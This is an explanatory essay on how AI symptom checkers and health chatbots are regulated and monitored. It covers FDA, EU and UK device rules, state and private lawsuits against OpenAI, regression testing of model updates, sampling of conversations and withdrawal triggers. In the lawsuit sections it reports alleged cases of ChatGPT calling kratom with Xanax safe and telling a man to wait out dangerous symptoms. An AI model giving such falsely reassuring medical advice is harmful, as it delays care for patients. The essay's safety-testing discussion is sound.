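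The recent documents don't settle this. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the January guidance covers only software for professionals. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which rates risk by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong answer. By those criteria, a list of common causes of a sore throat would carry less risk than "stay at home tonight", because the second tells the user what to do and could delay treatment of an abscess.

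The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices, as Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It also doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk requires. The FDA states on its web page that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. Patients, providers and companies had sent in hundreds of comments by the time the comment period closed on 19 October (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

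MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but, as of September, none that uses generative AI. A company developing a generative AI chatbot therefore has no authorised example to follow.

### Device rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sets stricter formal requirements. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Some older checkers can stay in the lowest class until the end of 2028 if their makers don't change them significantly.

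The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI devices that need an independent assessment, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. Under either timetable, they do not yet bind symptom checkers in December 2026. The Commission has also proposed changes to how the device rules classify software, so a developer should check the current text before planning a launch.

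Great Britain's medical device regulations derive from older EU rules, which let the makers of many symptom checkers certify their own products. The MHRA announced in 2022 that it would move much of this software into higher risk classes, and since June 2025 device makers have had stronger duties to monitor products in use. The agency said in 2023 that a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but a model built or adapted for a medical purpose probably is one.

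### A general chatbot with a disclaimer

These rules can treat two products differently even when they give the same advice. An app sold for checking symptoms falls under the device rules because of its stated purpose, but a general-purpose chatbot may not if its company states that it is not for diagnosis. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are not currently under the FDA's purview.

There are good reasons to judge software by its intended use. Otherwise a search engine or an online encyclopedia could become a medical device because people look up their symptoms there. Symptom checking is also a small part of how people use general chatbots, and reviewing every update for it would delay improvements for everyone else. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to keep software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device out of its framework.

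But a missed heart attack is equally dangerous whichever product misses it. The rule also discourages testing, since a company that tests its chatbot for symptom checking and says so takes on duties that a company with a disclaimer avoids. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are among the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

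It is reasonable to argue for exempting an all-purpose chatbot from the device rules, but the case is much weaker for a health feature. OpenAI invites users of Health in ChatGPT to connect their hospital records, and describes GPT-5.6 Sol as its strongest model for health questions. A disclaimer does little to change what users reasonably expect from such a product. Under the MHRA's guidance on software, general disclaimers are already unacceptable when a company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. Regulators could apply the device rules to health features and exempt the general chatbot, but they would then have to stop companies from moving the same function back into the main chat.

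### Lawsuits over medical advice

US states have turned to consumer-protection law, which concerns what a company told its customers, so they don't have to prove that ChatGPT is a medical device.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company's advertisements promoted ChatGPT for managing healthcare without disclosing that it can be wrong. It also cites the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who, according to his parents' lawsuit, took the herbal drug kratom with Xanax after receiving advice from ChatGPT that the combination was safe.

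In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General cites the Oxford trial but misstates its findings, claiming that AI misdiagnosed people as often as they misdiagnosed themselves. The models did very well alone, but the people using them did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. The Attorney General also repeats the story of the two users who got opposite advice, without mentioning that only one had reported a sudden headache.

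Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Most of the coverage concerned harm to teenagers, but Iowa's suit also alleges dangerous medical advice (Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. This reply addresses the claims about children more directly than the claim about medical advice.

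In a private suit, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that GPT-4o dismissed his dizziness and blood pressure swings and told him to wait for eight to ten more episodes before treating the symptoms as serious. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT* (2026), he delayed care for about six weeks and nearly died of a blood clot in the lungs in July 2025. He asked a California court to halt OpenAI's health product until independent auditors had verified its safety. OpenAI launched the product to the public the next day, with a warning that ChatGPT can still get medical questions wrong.

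OpenAI responded to the suit by saying that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026)). Winters's account, like the states' claims, is an allegation, and his complaint quotes only parts of long conversations. The account is still useful to testers because almost no published test follows a patient whose symptoms develop over six weeks.

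### Testing every model update

After release, the developer should rerun a fixed, private set of cases whenever the model or its instructions change. David Wong, one of Babylon's critics in *The Lancet*, says in Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* that developers can change this kind of technology very quickly, though its potential effects are huge.

The developer should compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose the old version misses 3 of 300 emergencies and the new one misses 6. They have one miss in common, so the new version catches two emergencies that the old one missed and misses five that the old one caught. A five-to-two split could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45), so a rule that blocks only statistically significant declines would let this update through, even though the miss rate may have doubled. It is safer to hold the update until clinicians have read the five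 new misses and the developer has rerun those cases several times.

A company that builds on someone else's model also has to know when that model changes. According to Covington, the FDA asks in its discussion paper whether contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect such updates. The company can stay on one version of the model if the provider allows it, and can run a few dozen test cases every day to catch unannounced changes. Each version in use needs its own test. At launch, Health in ChatGPT gave free users GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users GPT-5.6 Sol, so test results for one would not have applied to the other.

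### Reviewing conversations and later diagnoses

A fixed test set can't reveal problems that its designers didn't foresee, so clinicians also need to read a sample of real conversations, with users' permission and after names are removed. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, reports that the FDA is considering this kind of sampling, along with repeated benchmarks and checks for declining performance. In exchange, the agency may accept more uncertainty before approval, though Lenz notes that it has been reluctant to do so in practice.

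Random sampling alone finds few emergencies. If 3% of users have one, 500 random conversations contain about 15. A developer can use a program to flag possible emergencies and have clinicians read more of those, but the program will miss some. Suppose it flags 5,000 of 100,000 conversations. Clinicians read 300 flagged conversations and find unsafe advice in 12, then read 300 unflagged ones and find it in one. That implies about 200 unsafe conversations among the flagged ones and about 320 among the rest. The second estimate is very rough (the 95% interval runs from 8 to about 1,750), but a team that read only flagged conversations would not know that most of the unsafe ones might be unflagged.

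Reviewers should also read some users' full histories. According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, Winters alleges that the chatbot first told him to see a physician but dropped that advice in later conversations. A reviewer who read only the first conversation would have missed the change.

The developer can also compare advice with later diagnoses, where the law and the user's consent allow it. Suppose 20,000 users receive self-care advice and 40 are admitted to hospital within a week. Some of the 40 will have had symptoms nobody could have recognised as serious, and others will have been admitted for something unrelated. Clinicians therefore have to read all 40 conversations, and the developer needs the admission rate among similar people who called a nurse line for comparison. Records from one hospital group also miss patients who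 went elsewhere or died at home.

### Incident reports and withdrawal

Users, relatives, doctors and outsiders such as Watkins need a simple way to report harm. Device makers generally have to report serious incidents to the regulator within 15 days in the EU and Great Britain, and deaths and serious injuries within 30 days in the United States. A chatbot outside the device rules has no equivalent duty under them, so its developer should voluntarily adopt a similar one and publish the results. *Will online symptom checkers improve health care in Australia?* called in 2020 for formal approval of checkers, followed by transparent monitoring of users' outcomes. A low number of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a patient with a late diagnosis may never connect it to a chat.

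The developer should decide in advance what will trigger a withdrawal, since a company with millions of users will find it hard to choose a strict limit after something has gone wrong. Reasonable triggers include:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The new version misses an emergency that the old one caught | Hold the update until clinicians have reviewed the case |
| The provider changes the model without notice | Return to a tested version or switch off urgency advice |
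| Missed emergencies exceed the limit in the safety case | Withdraw the current version |
| Advice may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Suspend advice on that complaint the same day and search for similar conversations |

Returning to an earlier version of the model may be impossible if the provider has retired it, so the developer needs a fallback that doesn't depend on a model, such as a fixed page with warning signs and the number of the local urgent-care line. Switching off the whole product can also do harm if users then consult something worse, so suspending advice on one complaint, or one type of advice, is often better. The clinician who makes that decision should have the authority to act without approval from the people responsible for the product's growth.
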